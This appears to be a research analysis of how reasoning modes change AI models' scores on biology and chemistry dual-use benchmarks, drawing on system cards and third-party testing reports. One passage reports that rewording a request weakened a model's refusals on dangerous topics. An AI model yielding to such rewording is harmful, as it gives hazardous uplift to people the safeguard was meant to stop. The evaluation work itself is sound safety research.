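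Reasoning models kept more of their lead on tasks that required finding a fault without multiple-choice answers. On open-ended ProtocolQA, GPT-4.5 gained only about two points over GPT-4o, while o1 had gained eight and deep research reached 28%. The gap between GPT-4.5 and o1 is only six or seven questions, so it could easily be noise. BioLP-Bench is better evidence. GPT-4.5 did worse there than o1, deep research and o3-mini. Since OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its most knowledgeable model, o3-mini's lead is unlikely to come from knowing more biology. That lead fits the prediction that reasoning helps a model spot a step that contradicts the rest of a protocol.

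The CTF results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. GPT-4.5 did slightly better than o1 on high-school and collegiate challenges and much worse on professional ones. Harder challenges probably take more steps, and small differences in reliability matter more over a long sequence. But the professional challenges were only part of a set of just over 100, and o1 did no better on them than o1-preview.

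The widest gap was on tasks outside biology and hacking. OpenAI had agents carry out long jobs in a Linux terminal, such as setting up a server to run another AI model. GPT-4.5 scored 40% and deep research scored 78%. This is weaker evidence that reasoning helps agents than the scores suggest, because OpenAI had written the software for these tests with o1 in mind, and GPT-4.5 is a different kind of model.

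Refusals made one comparison useless. The launch version of GPT-4.5 scored 0% on all five stages of the long-form biology questions because it refused to answer, while the version without the additional safety training scored between 0% and 59%.

GPT-4.5, a bigger chat model, matched most of the early gains on biology tests when the answer choices were listed, so reasoning was not the only possible source of those gains. The results don't show how much reasoning contributes to a model of a given size.

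### Which versions of GPT-5 OpenAI tested

GPT-5, released in August 2025, seemed to offer a cleaner comparison because it included both a fast chat model, gpt-5-main, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. Software chose between them for each question. A third version, gpt-5-thinking-pro, ran gpt-5-thinking along several lines of reasoning in parallel.

OpenAI ran its biology tests on gpt-5-thinking. It also tested gpt-5-thinking-pro because parallel computation can raise some scores and gpt-5-thinking was already close to the threshold for High capability. Its discussion of the biology results doesn't mention gpt-5-main. This choice makes sense for a developer deciding what safeguards a release needs, because that decision depends only on the strongest version. But it left no comparison between the fast and thinking models on biological tasks, even though OpenAI released both on the same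 day.

In medicine, gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking did take the same test. On the hardest questions in HealthBench, which grades answers to health queries, GPT-4o scored 0.0%, gpt-5-main 25.5% and gpt-5-thinking 46.2%. gpt-5-thinking scored 46 points higher than GPT-4o, but crediting reasoning with the whole gain would be misleading, because the new chat model, gpt-5-main, made more than half of it. Some of gpt-5-main's gain may also come from reasoning, since developers can train chat models on text written by reasoning models.

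gpt-5-thinking barely improved on o3, the previous reasoning model, in biology. OpenAI built a new test, TroubleshootingBench, from 52 laboratory protocols that scientists had used themselves and that were not available online. An expert wrote three questions about realistic mistakes for each protocol. gpt-5-thinking scored highest, one point ahead of o3, but o3 still scored higher on the older multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge. SecureBio also found little difference between the two models on the Virology Capabilities Test, where gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4% and o3 scored 42.0%.

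In OpenAI's cyber-range tests, gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than the larger gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI ran five scenarios 30 times each. Without hints, gpt-5-thinking solved none of them, while gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one scenario twice. With hints, the smaller model also became the first to solve the scenario that looked hardest, an attack on a simulated online shop. OpenAI thought this was probably because gpt-5-thinking usually made shorter attempts. If so, how much work a model does in an attempt can matter more than its size. But the two models also differ in other ways, and two successes in 30 runs are weak evidence for any explanation.

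### Reasoning models compared with reasoning models

By 2026, nearly every comparison was between one reasoning model and the next. The scores of OpenAI's models on the Virology Capabilities Test show what happened after the switch from chat models was complete. These scores are lower than o1's 59% because this version of the test requires the solver to select every correct answer.

| Model | Date | Score |
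|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 42.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | August 2025 | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61% |

SecureBio obtained the GPT-5.5 score by testing a pre-release version of the model. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to outscore every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the next figure, for the model running without Codex, OpenAI's software for agents. The last two come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which leaves out questions that the model refused. The rise is too large for these differences in settings to explain much of it.

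Scores rose about 19 points from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, close to the 18 points that separated o1 from GPT-4o on the easier version. The entire 19-point gain occurred among reasoning models. Longer or better reinforcement learning, new data, larger models or better handling of images may be responsible. These figures don't separate the causes any better than the comparison with GPT-4o does.

SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than earlier models on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge, and saw no step change in biological capability. Ideation also remained a weak point. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science worked with a version of the model without safeguards. They gave it short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might,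 and concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. Two years earlier, every model had done poorly on OpenAI's ideation questions, and o1 had given little help with new designs. The tests differ too much to rule out some improvement in ideation, but any gains were clearly smaller than the large gains in troubleshooting.

In one of OpenAI's newest tests, which Turner describes, GPT-6.2 Astra had to run a simulated laboratory project on three harmless organisms that would take several weeks in reality. It had to design the experiments, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes without further instructions. Another test used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, which the model could not have memorised. It had to predict whether each experiment would support a given hypothesis. Both tests are much closer than multiple-choice questions to the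 planning and troubleshooting that scientists do. OpenAI has not yet decided what score on the laboratory simulation would be worrying.

These later results seldom show how a score depends on the amount of reasoning. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5's knowledge at a single, very high reasoning setting. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it compared versions with different safeguards rather than different levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI had run GPT-5's risk tests at the greatest answer length the model was trained to produce, which was longer than customers could select. Using the maximum makes sense when testing for the worst case, but testers can't tell from one setting whether the model would have scored as well with less reasoning.

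The chat baseline has almost disappeared. In August 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, its quick-answer model, with models that include an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. Paying users set that model's effort with a slider, which in principle allows a better experiment than comparisons with GPT-4o did, because a tester can vary the effort and keep the model the same. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for the life sciences, still includes the older tests ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench.

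### Could o1 help non-experts?

OpenAI concluded from its biology tests that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and rated the model Medium risk for that reason. It also concluded that o1 did not enable non-experts to create such a threat, because that requires hands-on laboratory skills "that the models cannot replace".

The claim about experts had modest but relevant support, since six experts had used o1 and found it helpful. The claim about non-experts had no such support. In OpenAI's biology tests, models worked alone, experts rated answers, or experts used the model. None of the tests had novices use the model, and none took place in a laboratory.

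OpenAI had said the same about o1-preview. In November 2024, the researcher Luca Righetti objected on the forum LessWrong that the model's test results did not clearly establish this. He pointed out that o1-preview had done about as well as experts on one troubleshooting test, and that OpenAI had given no human score for another. Matching experts on a written test is hardly evidence that a model is useless to a novice, although it might still be.

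The card for o1, published two weeks later, partly met the objection by including expert scores for the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and the harder, open-ended form of ProtocolQA. The model beat the median expert on tacit knowledge but fell well short on ProtocolQA. Neither test measured what a novice could do with its help.

OpenAI's remaining argument, about laboratory skill, is reasonable because a single step that a person can't perform may ruin a procedure, however good the plan is. But it assumes that a model can't teach the skill or talk someone through a failure, and o1 had improved at troubleshooting. Righetti's criticism shows only that OpenAI had not tested whether o1 could help novices.

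OpenAI's position changed over the following months. When it summarized GPT-4.5's biology results, it repeated its conclusion about experts almost word for word but dropped the sentence about non-experts. By August 2025 it was treating gpt-5-thinking as High capability in biology and chemistry, a level it defined as being able to meaningfully help a novice, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so. OpenAI was now treating the lack of evidence as a reason for caution, after treating it as reassuring in 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) extended the High rating to all three models in that family, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

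SecureBio still distinguished between novices and experts when it assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but for a different reason. Its virologists and microbiologists questioned the model for about 22 hours. The model tended to discuss dangerous topics in general terms and leave out practical detail, which SecureBio thought would probably limit its value to a novice. An experienced person could do more with high-level advice about where a project was likely to get stuck. The model was less useful to novices because it withheld details, not because it lacked competence, and SecureBio found that rewording a request could weaken its refusals.

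## The same model with thinking on and off in biology and chemistry

OpenAI's comparisons could not isolate reasoning from the other differences between its models. Testing one model in two modes avoids most of this problem. For its July 2025 risk report, Shanghai AI Lab ran three such models on the same biology and chemistry tests, once with thinking on and once with it off. They were Alibaba's Qwen-3-8b and Qwen-3-32b, which have 8 and 32 billion parameters, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than these, so the scores are out of date, but the differences between modes are still useful.

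### What the tests asked

ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench both test troubleshooting. ProtocolQA has 108 questions and lists possible fixes for each, while BioLP-Bench gives no options to choose from. A second language model marks each BioLP-Bench answer by comparing it with the original and altered passages. BioLP-Bench's protocols cover 11 laboratory techniques, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which also used the benchmark. The experts who set BioLP-Bench's human baseline had at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and some hands-on experience, so they were not necessarily specialists in the technique they were checking.

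SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios come from LAB-Bench, the same collection as ProtocolQA. SeqQA asks about DNA and protein sequences. Its makers expected models to use software, but Shanghai AI Lab provided none, so the models had to work through the sequences in writing. Cloning Scenarios has 33 tasks about copying and joining pieces of DNA, chosen because people find them hard.

The other tests are closer to exams. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP, partly to test methods for making models forget hazardous knowledge. The expert baseline on its chemistry questions is 43.3%, well below the baseline on its biology questions. ChemBench supplied 675 multiple-choice questions about chemical toxicity and safety. Shanghai AI Lab took two sets of questions from the SciKnowEval benchmark, 510 on whether a given protein is toxic and 870 similar ones about molecules.

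Models answered each question once, except in Cloning Scenarios, where they had three runs. The prompts were simple, and Shanghai AI Lab warned that a determined attacker might get stronger performance from the models.

### What thinking added

Each pair in the table shows the score with thinking off, then the score with thinking on. Scores are percentages, and the last column is the average of the three gains.

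| Test | Qwen-3-8b | Qwen-3-32b | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein toxicity | 47.1 → 84.7 | 80.4 → 86.4 | 72.5 → 86.7 | +19.3 |
| ProtocolQA | 29.6 → 52.8 | 46.3 → 63.0 | 63.0 → 73.2 | +16.7 |
| SeqQA | 32.3 → 40.2 | 36.3 → 39.9 | 47.3 → 57.2 | +7.1 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 54.7 → 61.8 | 60.3 → 67.2 | 72.3 → 75.3 | +5.7 |
| ChemBench, toxicity and safety | 31.4 → 38.7 | 38.4 → 44.9 | 47.7 → 45.8 | +4.0 |
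| BioLP-Bench | 9.1 → 12.2 | 15.4 → 18.9 | 28.0 → 30.3 | +3.0 |
| Cloning Scenarios | 24.2 → 21.2 | 21.2 → 24.2 | 39.4 → 45.5 | +2.0 |
| WMDP, biology | 77.0 → 78.6 | 82.9 → 83.4 | 86.3 → 87.1 | +1.0 |
| Molecular toxicity | 55.6 → 57.4 | 55.3 → 55.7 | 61.3 → 60.3 | +0.4 |

Shanghai AI Lab concluded that reasoning models consistently do better than their standard counterparts. Scores rose in 24 of these 27 comparisons. But the average gain ranged from almost nothing to 19 points depending on the type of task, so the results for each type are more informative than the overall trend.

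Much of the gain on the protein task came from one model, Qwen-3-8b. It scored 47.1% with thinking off, which is about chance if half the proteins were toxic, and 38 points higher with thinking on. The other two models gained an average of ten points.

On ProtocolQA, thinking removed 33% of Qwen-3-8b's errors, 31% of Qwen-3-32b's and 28% of Claude's. Qwen-3-8b gained 23 points and Claude 10, mainly because Claude had fewer wrong answers to correct. If thinking removed a similar share of errors in stronger models, it would still be useful on this kind of question, but each new model would gain fewer points from it.

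### How well the gains fit the prediction

If the earlier account is right, gains should be large where a model can work out the answer from the question and small where it needs to know a fact. The results on ProtocolQA and WMDP's biology questions fit this well. ProtocolQA questions contain plenty to reason about, and the gain was 17 points. Most WMDP questions test knowledge, and the gain in biology was one point.

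That one point is weaker support than it seems, because all three models already scored at least 77% with thinking off, which left less room for improvement. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide much information about models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks. Lack of room does not explain everything, though, because thinking removed about 15% of the errors on WMDP's chemistry questions but only 5% on its biology questions. The chemistry questions may involve more calculation, but Shanghai AI Lab did not break the scores down by type of question.

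Thinking should have helped more on SeqQA than on most tests, since the question includes the sequence and the model has to work through it. Thinking raised the score by seven points, which is less than we would expect from this account.

The toxicity tests don't fit the original account well. They are nearly the same task, one for proteins and the other for molecules, yet thinking added 19 points on the first and almost nothing on the second. Perhaps a model can often place a protein in a known toxic family, while a molecule's effects depend on measurements that the model can neither recall nor derive. That explanation is easy to give after seeing the results, but we could not have used the original account to predict which test would gain.

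Thinking added only three points on BioLP-Bench, where models have to find a planted mistake. This is the most serious mismatch with the expectation that reasoning helps with checking. ProtocolQA may have gained much more partly because it lists answer options, so a model can check whether each suggested fix would have prevented the failure. On BioLP-Bench, the model first has to find the suspicious step among many sound ones.

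Many planted mistakes may also contradict nothing else in the protocol. If the instructions for the yeast experiment said to use water at 80°C, the other steps might all be consistent with that, and a reader would have to know that water that hot kills yeast. BioLP-Bench may therefore test knowledge more than the prediction assumed.

OpenAI's results complicate this explanation, because the small reasoning model o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 on BioLP-Bench even though it probably knows less biology. Both findings could hold if o3-mini benefited more from its reinforcement learning, whose effects remain when thinking is off, than from the length of its answers.

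Shanghai AI Lab also ran three parts of LAB-Bench that test knowledge of what particular papers, supplements and databases contain. Models normally need search tools for these questions and had none, yet thinking raised the average scores by four or five points. Thinking may have improved recall, or it may have made the models more willing to guess. With thinking off, Claude scored 2.4% on the questions about supplements, far below chance, so it was probably choosing an option that means "insufficient information". It may have chosen that option less often with thinking on. At least some ProtocolQA questions offer a similar option, so more guessing may also explain part of the gain there.

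### How much could be chance

Claude's ten-point gain on ProtocolQA amounts to 11 questions, from 68 right answers to 79. Treating the two runs as independent samples of 108 questions, the standard error of the difference is:

√[(0.630 × 0.370 + 0.732 × 0.268) ÷ 108] ≈ 0.063

Claude's gain of 10.2 points is about 1.6 times its standard error of 6.3 points. If thinking made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about one time in nine. Qwen-3-32b's gain is 2.5 standard errors. Qwen-3-8b's is about 3.5, which would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The evidence that thinking helps on ProtocolQA therefore comes mainly from the two Qwen models, though Claude also scored higher with thinking on.

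The calculation doesn't account for each model answering the same questions in both modes. If thinking corrected 11 of Claude's answers and spoiled none, the gain would be 3.3 standard errors, which is strong evidence. If it corrected 30 and spoiled 19, the net gain would still be 11 questions, but the result would be back to about 1.6 standard errors. Shanghai AI Lab published only the totals, so we cannot tell which case is closer to what happened.

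BioLP-Bench has many more questions, but the gains are smaller. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives 95% margins of error of 2.3 to 3.1 points for four open models on this benchmark, so a three-point gain for any one model could easily be noise. However, all three models gained by a similar amount, and their average gain is about 2.7 standard errors, which suggests that thinking probably helps a little.

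Cloning Scenarios has so few tasks that it can show hardly anything about the effect of thinking. Each task is worth three points, and the margin of error on the average gain is about 12 points either way. The smaller Qwen model appeared to do worse with thinking on, but only by the equivalent of one task.

Later testers have mostly repeated their runs. SecureBio ran each of its written tests on GPT-5.5 at least ten times. *BioAlchemy* (2026) averaged results over ten runs when it used ProtocolQA, SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios to evaluate models trained on questions from the biological literature. Repeating runs reduces the noise from a model answering the same question differently each time, but it can't make up for a test having only 33 tasks.

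### Answer limits and refusals

Shanghai AI Lab did not say whether its 4,096-token limit for non-reasoning models also applied to models with both modes, but presumably it did when thinking was off. An answer cut off before its conclusion would probably be marked wrong. The limit is unlikely to explain the large ProtocolQA gains, because it allows about 3,000 words, which is ample for picking an option from a list. It would matter if a model with thinking off tried to reason at length anyway, as it might on a long sequence problem.

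Refusals are harder to rule out as an explanation, since thinking changed how often these models refused requests. As a partial check, Qwen-3-8b refused 47.6% of 600 hazardous chemistry prompts with thinking off and 47.9% with it on, so refusals probably had little to do with its gains of about seven points on each of the chemistry exams, WMDP and ChemBench.

The results for the other two models are harder to interpret. Qwen-3-32b's refusals on those prompts fell from 72.2% to 41.8% with thinking on, so some of its gain in chemistry may come from answering more questions. Claude's refusals rose from 78.4% to 93.9%. If Claude also refused more exam questions, that could have hidden a gain or caused the small losses on ChemBench and molecular toxicity. Models usually refuse exam questions far less often than explicit requests for help with something dangerous, but Shanghai AI Lab did not report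 refusals on the exams.

Refusals can be frequent enough to matter. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the questions on a test about human pathogens, so it also calculated scores using only the questions a model answered. These scores measure competence better, but they create another problem when comparing the same model with thinking on and off. If the model refuses different questions in each mode, the two scores are based on different sets of questions.

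### Training to reason and time to think

The gap is much bigger between DeepSeek's chat model and its reasoning model. In Shanghai AI Lab's biology results, the March 2025 version of V3 scored 48.1% on ProtocolQA and the May 2025 version of R1 scored 76.9%, two points below human experts. This gap reflects R1's reinforcement learning as well as any effect of thinking, and DeepSeek had also used additional computation and new methods to train the May version.

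The table sets this pair beside others from the same tests. QwQ-32b is a reasoning model that Alibaba built on Qwen-2.5.

| Comparison | ProtocolQA | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, thinking off → on (mean gain) | +16.7 | +3.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 48.1 → 76.9 | 11.4 → 20.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-32b → QwQ-32b | 36.1 → 57.4 | 8.0 → 21.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on → Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off | 73.2 → 63.9 | 30.3 → 44.6 |

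On ProtocolQA, the gain from switching thinking on equaled more than half of the gain from V3 to R1 and most of the gain from Qwen-2.5-32b to QwQ-32b. On BioLP-Bench, switching thinking on added only about three points, while R1 gained 9.5 over V3 and QwQ-32b gained 13.6 over Qwen-2.5-32b, similar to the 13 to 16 points that the o1 models gained over GPT-4o. These are different models, so subtracting one gain from another gives only a rough estimate, but most of the improvement at finding planted mistakes seems to have come from something other than longer thinking.

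With thinking off, Qwen-3-32b scored 15.4% on BioLP-Bench, nearly double the 8.0% of Qwen-2.5-32b, an older chat model of the same size. Reinforcement learning is a plausible source of this gain, because a model trained to reason may learn to notice a faulty step without writing much down. Qwen-3 could also have benefited from newer and better data, and the two effects can't be separated using these scores.

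Whatever Anthropic changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 improved results on this test far more than thinking did. Sonnet 4 found 357 of the 800 planted mistakes with thinking off, while 3.7 Sonnet found 242 with thinking on. Without thinking, Sonnet 4 also beat the human experts by six points and came within a point of OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model in the report.

The order was reversed on ProtocolQA, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on scored nine points more than Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking off. With thinking off for both, Claude Sonnet 4 scored only one point more. Shanghai AI Lab did not test Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking on, so it is unclear whether thinking would have raised its score as much as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

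For misuse, BioLP-Bench is probably a better guide than ProtocolQA to how much a model could help someone whose experiment has failed, because that person has no list of fixes that includes the right one. If so, turning thinking off would do little to limit a model's competence at troubleshooting. Someone who already has several possible explanations and asks the model to choose among them has a task more like those in ProtocolQA, and would benefit more from thinking.

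### What later tests add

Shanghai AI Lab updated its report in February 2026 but dropped biology and chemistry. The new version covers cyber offense, persuasion, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research.

Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework behind the original report with Shanghai AI Lab, did continue with biology. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarizes results from the third quarter of 2025 for models from 15 developers. Reasoning models scored far higher in capability than other models, while their safety scores were about the same. Four models beat human experts on BioLP-Bench, and two, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its reasoning mode, did so on Cloning Scenarios. GPT-5 at high effort reached 71.5 on SeqQA, against 79 for experts. But these results compare different models, so they have the same weakness as the comparison of V3 with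 R1. Developers tend to train their newest and best models to reason, which would put reasoning models ahead even if thinking did not improve their scores.

Scores on WMDP's chemistry questions rose only slightly over the same year. Thinking added about six points on those questions for Shanghai AI Lab's three models, so one might have expected the spread of reasoning models to raise scores more.

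For models released in 2026, the cleanest paired evidence comes from neighbouring fields. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) tested whether seven models could identify how a scientific citation misrepresents its source, with thinking on and off. The score was F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. With every category weighted equally, thinking raised the average score by 13 points. When the same answers were grouped into just two categories, the gain shrank to 1.4 points, and two models did slightly worse with thinking on. The paper concludes that thinking helps most when a model has to tell closely related alternatives apart.

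That would help explain the results in biology. The options in a ProtocolQA question can be several plausible changes to the same procedure, sometimes differing only in an amount or a time. The explanation fits the toxicity tests less well. Scores on the protein questions improved the most of all, although the model only had to decide whether a protein was toxic.

Results from medicine suggest that training can change how much a model benefits from thinking. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compared both modes of Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model, on HealthBench, which grades free-text answers to health questions. Thinking raised scores by only 0.85 points on the hardest questions and 4.05 on a set for professionals. The developers then trained separate thinking and non-thinking versions for medicine. Both improved, but the thinking version improved more, and the gaps grew to 9.61 and 8.98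 points. On four multiple-choice medical tests, however, the thinking version hardly changed, while the non-thinking one gained up to 2.5 points.

The size of the gap can therefore depend on what a developer trains a model to do with its thinking. None of the three models Shanghai AI Lab ran in both modes specialized in laboratory work, so their gains may understate what thinking would add to a model trained for that work. The medical results also suggest that a multiple-choice test could miss the gap, the reverse of what happened with ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench.

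New laboratory benchmarks could help settle this. *K-Bench* (2026) describes LABBench2, a successor to LAB-Bench that requires free-text answers in more realistic settings, and BenchBench-Protocol, which draws its tasks from real edits scientists made to published protocols. BenchBench-Protocol partly addresses Ho and Berg's objection that planted errors may not resemble real ones. Running one model on LABBench2 with thinking on and off would show how much of the ProtocolQA gain remains when the model isn't given a list of possible fixes.

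### Small models that copy R1

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released small models that it had distilled from R1's written reasoning. It matters whether these models keep the benefits of reasoning, because more people can run them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced groups. Small models don't have this barrier, and their developers can't monitor how people use them or withdraw them after release.

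The clearest test of distilled models with and without reasoning is in mathematics. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) compared three of them, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to the full R1. Reasoning raised the small models' accuracy on a set of 500 problems by about 10%, and R1's by about 5%. The researchers suggested that R1 already had enough knowledge to answer many questions without writing out its reasoning. Similarly, Qwen-3-8b, the weakest of Shanghai AI Lab's three paired models, had the largest point gain on ProtocolQA.

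Distillation seems to transfer a way of reasoning more than knowledge. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) trained the chat model Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 samples of R1's reasoning. The model's score on MMLU, the broad academic exam, was 74.1 before this training and 73.0 or 75.5 afterwards, depending on the training method. A distilled model may therefore reason about a protocol somewhat as R1 does without knowing any more biology than before.

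*CoT-Evo* (2025) has the most relevant evidence on scientific tasks. It trained small models on reasoning from several larger ones and tested them on BioProBench (laboratory protocols) and ChemCoTBench (chemistry). On the vast majority of tasks, the small models trained on reasoning from R1 or a large Qwen-3 reasoning model beat those trained on reasoning from other models. R1's reasoning was slightly worse than the Qwen model's on protocols because it sometimes included redundant steps. The paper suggests that protocol tasks depend more on understanding how one step leads to the next than on exploring many possibilities.

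So some of the benefit carries over to small models, at least on written tasks. The size of that benefit is uncertain, because the science experiments compared one teacher with another and did not run the students with thinking off. Small models are probably limited more by what they know than by how well they reason. On BioLP-Bench, Qwen-3-8b found 12.2% of the planted mistakes even with thinking on, less than half of what Claude 3.7 Sonnet found with thinking off.

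## Other controlled tests of chemical reasoning and experimental design

In most of Shanghai AI Lab's tests, the model had to find the right answer to a question or the mistake in a finished procedure. People planning an experiment also have to understand the molecules involved, choose a way to make them, and write or adapt a protocol. Researchers have tested some of these skills on harmless material. Reasoning seems to help a lot on one test and hurt on another, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers posed the questions and graded the answers.

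### Reading molecular structure

The largest gains are on ChemIQ, a set of 816 organic chemistry questions with no answer options. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025, *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*) built it because a model can often answer multiple-choice chemistry questions by elimination. On ChemBench, which is about 93% multiple choice, the reasoning model o1 had scored 64%, only three points more than the chat model GPT-4o at 61%.

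ChemIQ presents each molecule in SMILES, a notation that writes a structure as a line of text (ethanol is CCO). Some questions only require counting atoms or tracing a path between two of them. Others require predicting the product of a reaction or using nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data to work out how a molecule's atoms connect. The table gives the percentage of right answers for GPT-4o and for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at three levels of effort.

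| Task | GPT-4o | o3-mini, low | o3-mini, medium | o3-mini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting carbon atoms | 4.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 92.0 |
| Shortest path, standard notation | 11.1 | 40.7 | 70.4 | 88.9 |
| Shortest path, shuffled notation | 5.6 | 24.1 | 37.0 | 55.6 |
| Naming a molecule | 0.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 | 29.0 |
| Predicting a reaction's product | 17.8 | 35.6 | 51.1 | 55.6 |
| Structure from NMR, small molecules | 19.6 | 34.8 | 65.2 | 73.9 |
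| Structure from NMR, larger molecules | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| All 816 questions | 6.9 | 27.2 | 43.4 | 56.7 |

The last three columns all show the same model, so they are good evidence that longer reasoning helped. o3-mini wrote nearly 12 times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, and its score doubled. Zhao and colleagues saw no such gain when o4-mini reasoned for longer about obscure facts. This difference fits the earlier prediction, because most ChemIQ answers can be worked out from the text of the question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved, from 3.4% with thinking off to 20.8% with a small thinking budget and 35.0% with the largest.

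The gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini is harder to interpret. The researchers told models to give only the answer, and GPT-4o's replies to the counting questions averaged two tokens, so it could not work through the problems in writing as a chat model normally can. Formatting also affected scores. DeepSeek's R1 rose from 23.5% to 50.2% after the researchers wrote a program to extract answers from its badly formatted replies.

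Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped improving at about 55% once its budget reached 8,192 tokens. With larger budgets, the model wrote only slightly more, so the plateau doesn't show that further reasoning would be useless.

Much of the gain is on work that free software already does perfectly. Runcie and colleagues used one such program, RDKit, to produce the correct answers for the counting and path questions. Someone with a laptop could do the same, so a model that counts carbon atoms correctly adds little. The NMR results matter more, because no existing program can reliably interpret these spectra without an expert checking the result. But the researchers used simulated spectra, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on the larger molecules, solved only ten of 50.

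### Synthesis planning and chemical weapons

ChemIQ tests whether a model can predict what a reaction will make. Planning a synthesis means starting from the desired molecule and choosing a series of reactions that leads to it. A model that can't predict products will struggle to check such a plan, but predicting them may not be enough to find a route. Errors also compound across steps. If a model predicted each step of a five-step route with 55.6% accuracy, as o3-mini did at high effort on molecules in standard notation, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only about 5% of the time.

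ChemLLMBench, a 2023 benchmark, includes questions that work backwards from a product, but it predates reasoning models. Neither its results nor ChemIQ's show how much reasoning helps with planning a synthesis.

Designing a molecule to meet a set of requirements is also difficult, at least for small models. *MolecularIQ* (2026) tested this with several models built for chemistry. ChemDFM-R-14B, which has reasoning training, succeeded 16.7% of the time when the requirement concerned functional groups, the parts of a molecule that largely determine how it reacts. ChemDFM-13B, a model of similar size without that training, succeeded 2.2% of the time. But ChemDFM-R-14B scored below 10% on the other five kinds of requirement, and two smaller reasoning models scored no higher than 2.2% on any of the six.

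Very little of this work tests chemistry relevant to weapons. ChemIQ uses drug-like molecules and nine undergraduate-level reactions, chosen so that the product is clear without knowing the reaction conditions. None of its questions involve obtaining materials, choosing conditions, purifying a product, making it in larger amounts or handling it safely. Runcie and colleagues warn that the same advances could make it easier for non-experts to produce chemical threats, which is plausible, but ChemIQ can't confirm it. They also warn that recent safety assessments have put biology first. This matches OpenAI's report on o1, which left out its chemistry results.

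### Reading long DNA sequences

If reasoning helps whenever a question contains the information needed to answer it, it should also help models read DNA. *PhageBench* (Hou, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests models on raw DNA from bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and from other sources. Its 5,600 multiple-choice questions cover five tasks, including determining whether a sequence comes from a phage, whether a phage genome is complete, and which bacteria a phage infects. Guessing would score 40% on average.

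The researchers tested six models with and without a chain of thought. Reasoning raised the average score of GPT-5.2 from 47.2% to 51.0% and that of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max from 40.3% to 45.7%. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the six, gained only 0.4 points. The scores of three chat models prompted to reason changed by between −0.4 and +1.2 points and stayed close to chance.

In predicting a phage's host, GPT-5.2 gained six points with reasoning and Qwen3-Max gained seven, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 64.6% to 62.5%. Hou and colleagues suggest that Gemini's immediate answers about a sequence were more reliable than its written reasoning. But with 1,200 questions, a two-point drop is about one standard error, so it may be chance. The other two models' gains are too large to dismiss as chance.

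These gains are far smaller than those on ChemIQ, probably because the sequences are much longer. A drug-like molecule takes a few dozen characters to write in SMILES, and a model can go through them one at a time, but half of the DNA sequences were longer than about 29,800 letters. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified the gene that would settle the question. The gene was in the sequence, but the model wrote that repeated scans had failed to find it and gave the wrong answer. Hou and colleagues recommend giving models search tools because a model can identify what to look for and still be unable to find it by reasoning alone.

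### Writing a protocol

Reasoning models appear to do worse than chat models on SciRecipe-Eval, the most direct test of protocol writing. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-Experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-Based Reward Mechanism*, built the test from 400 published protocols. Its roughly 600 questions ask for a series of steps, and a program compares each answer with a reference. They also tested models on BioProBench, where questions about protocols have right or wrong answers. GPT-5 scored higher than its chat version, GPT-5 Chat, on BioProBench but lower on SciRecipe-Eval.

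| Test | GPT-5 Chat | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| SciRecipe-Eval, all tasks | 42.5 | 32.8 |
| SciRecipe-Eval, retrieving details | 57.2 | 40.5 |
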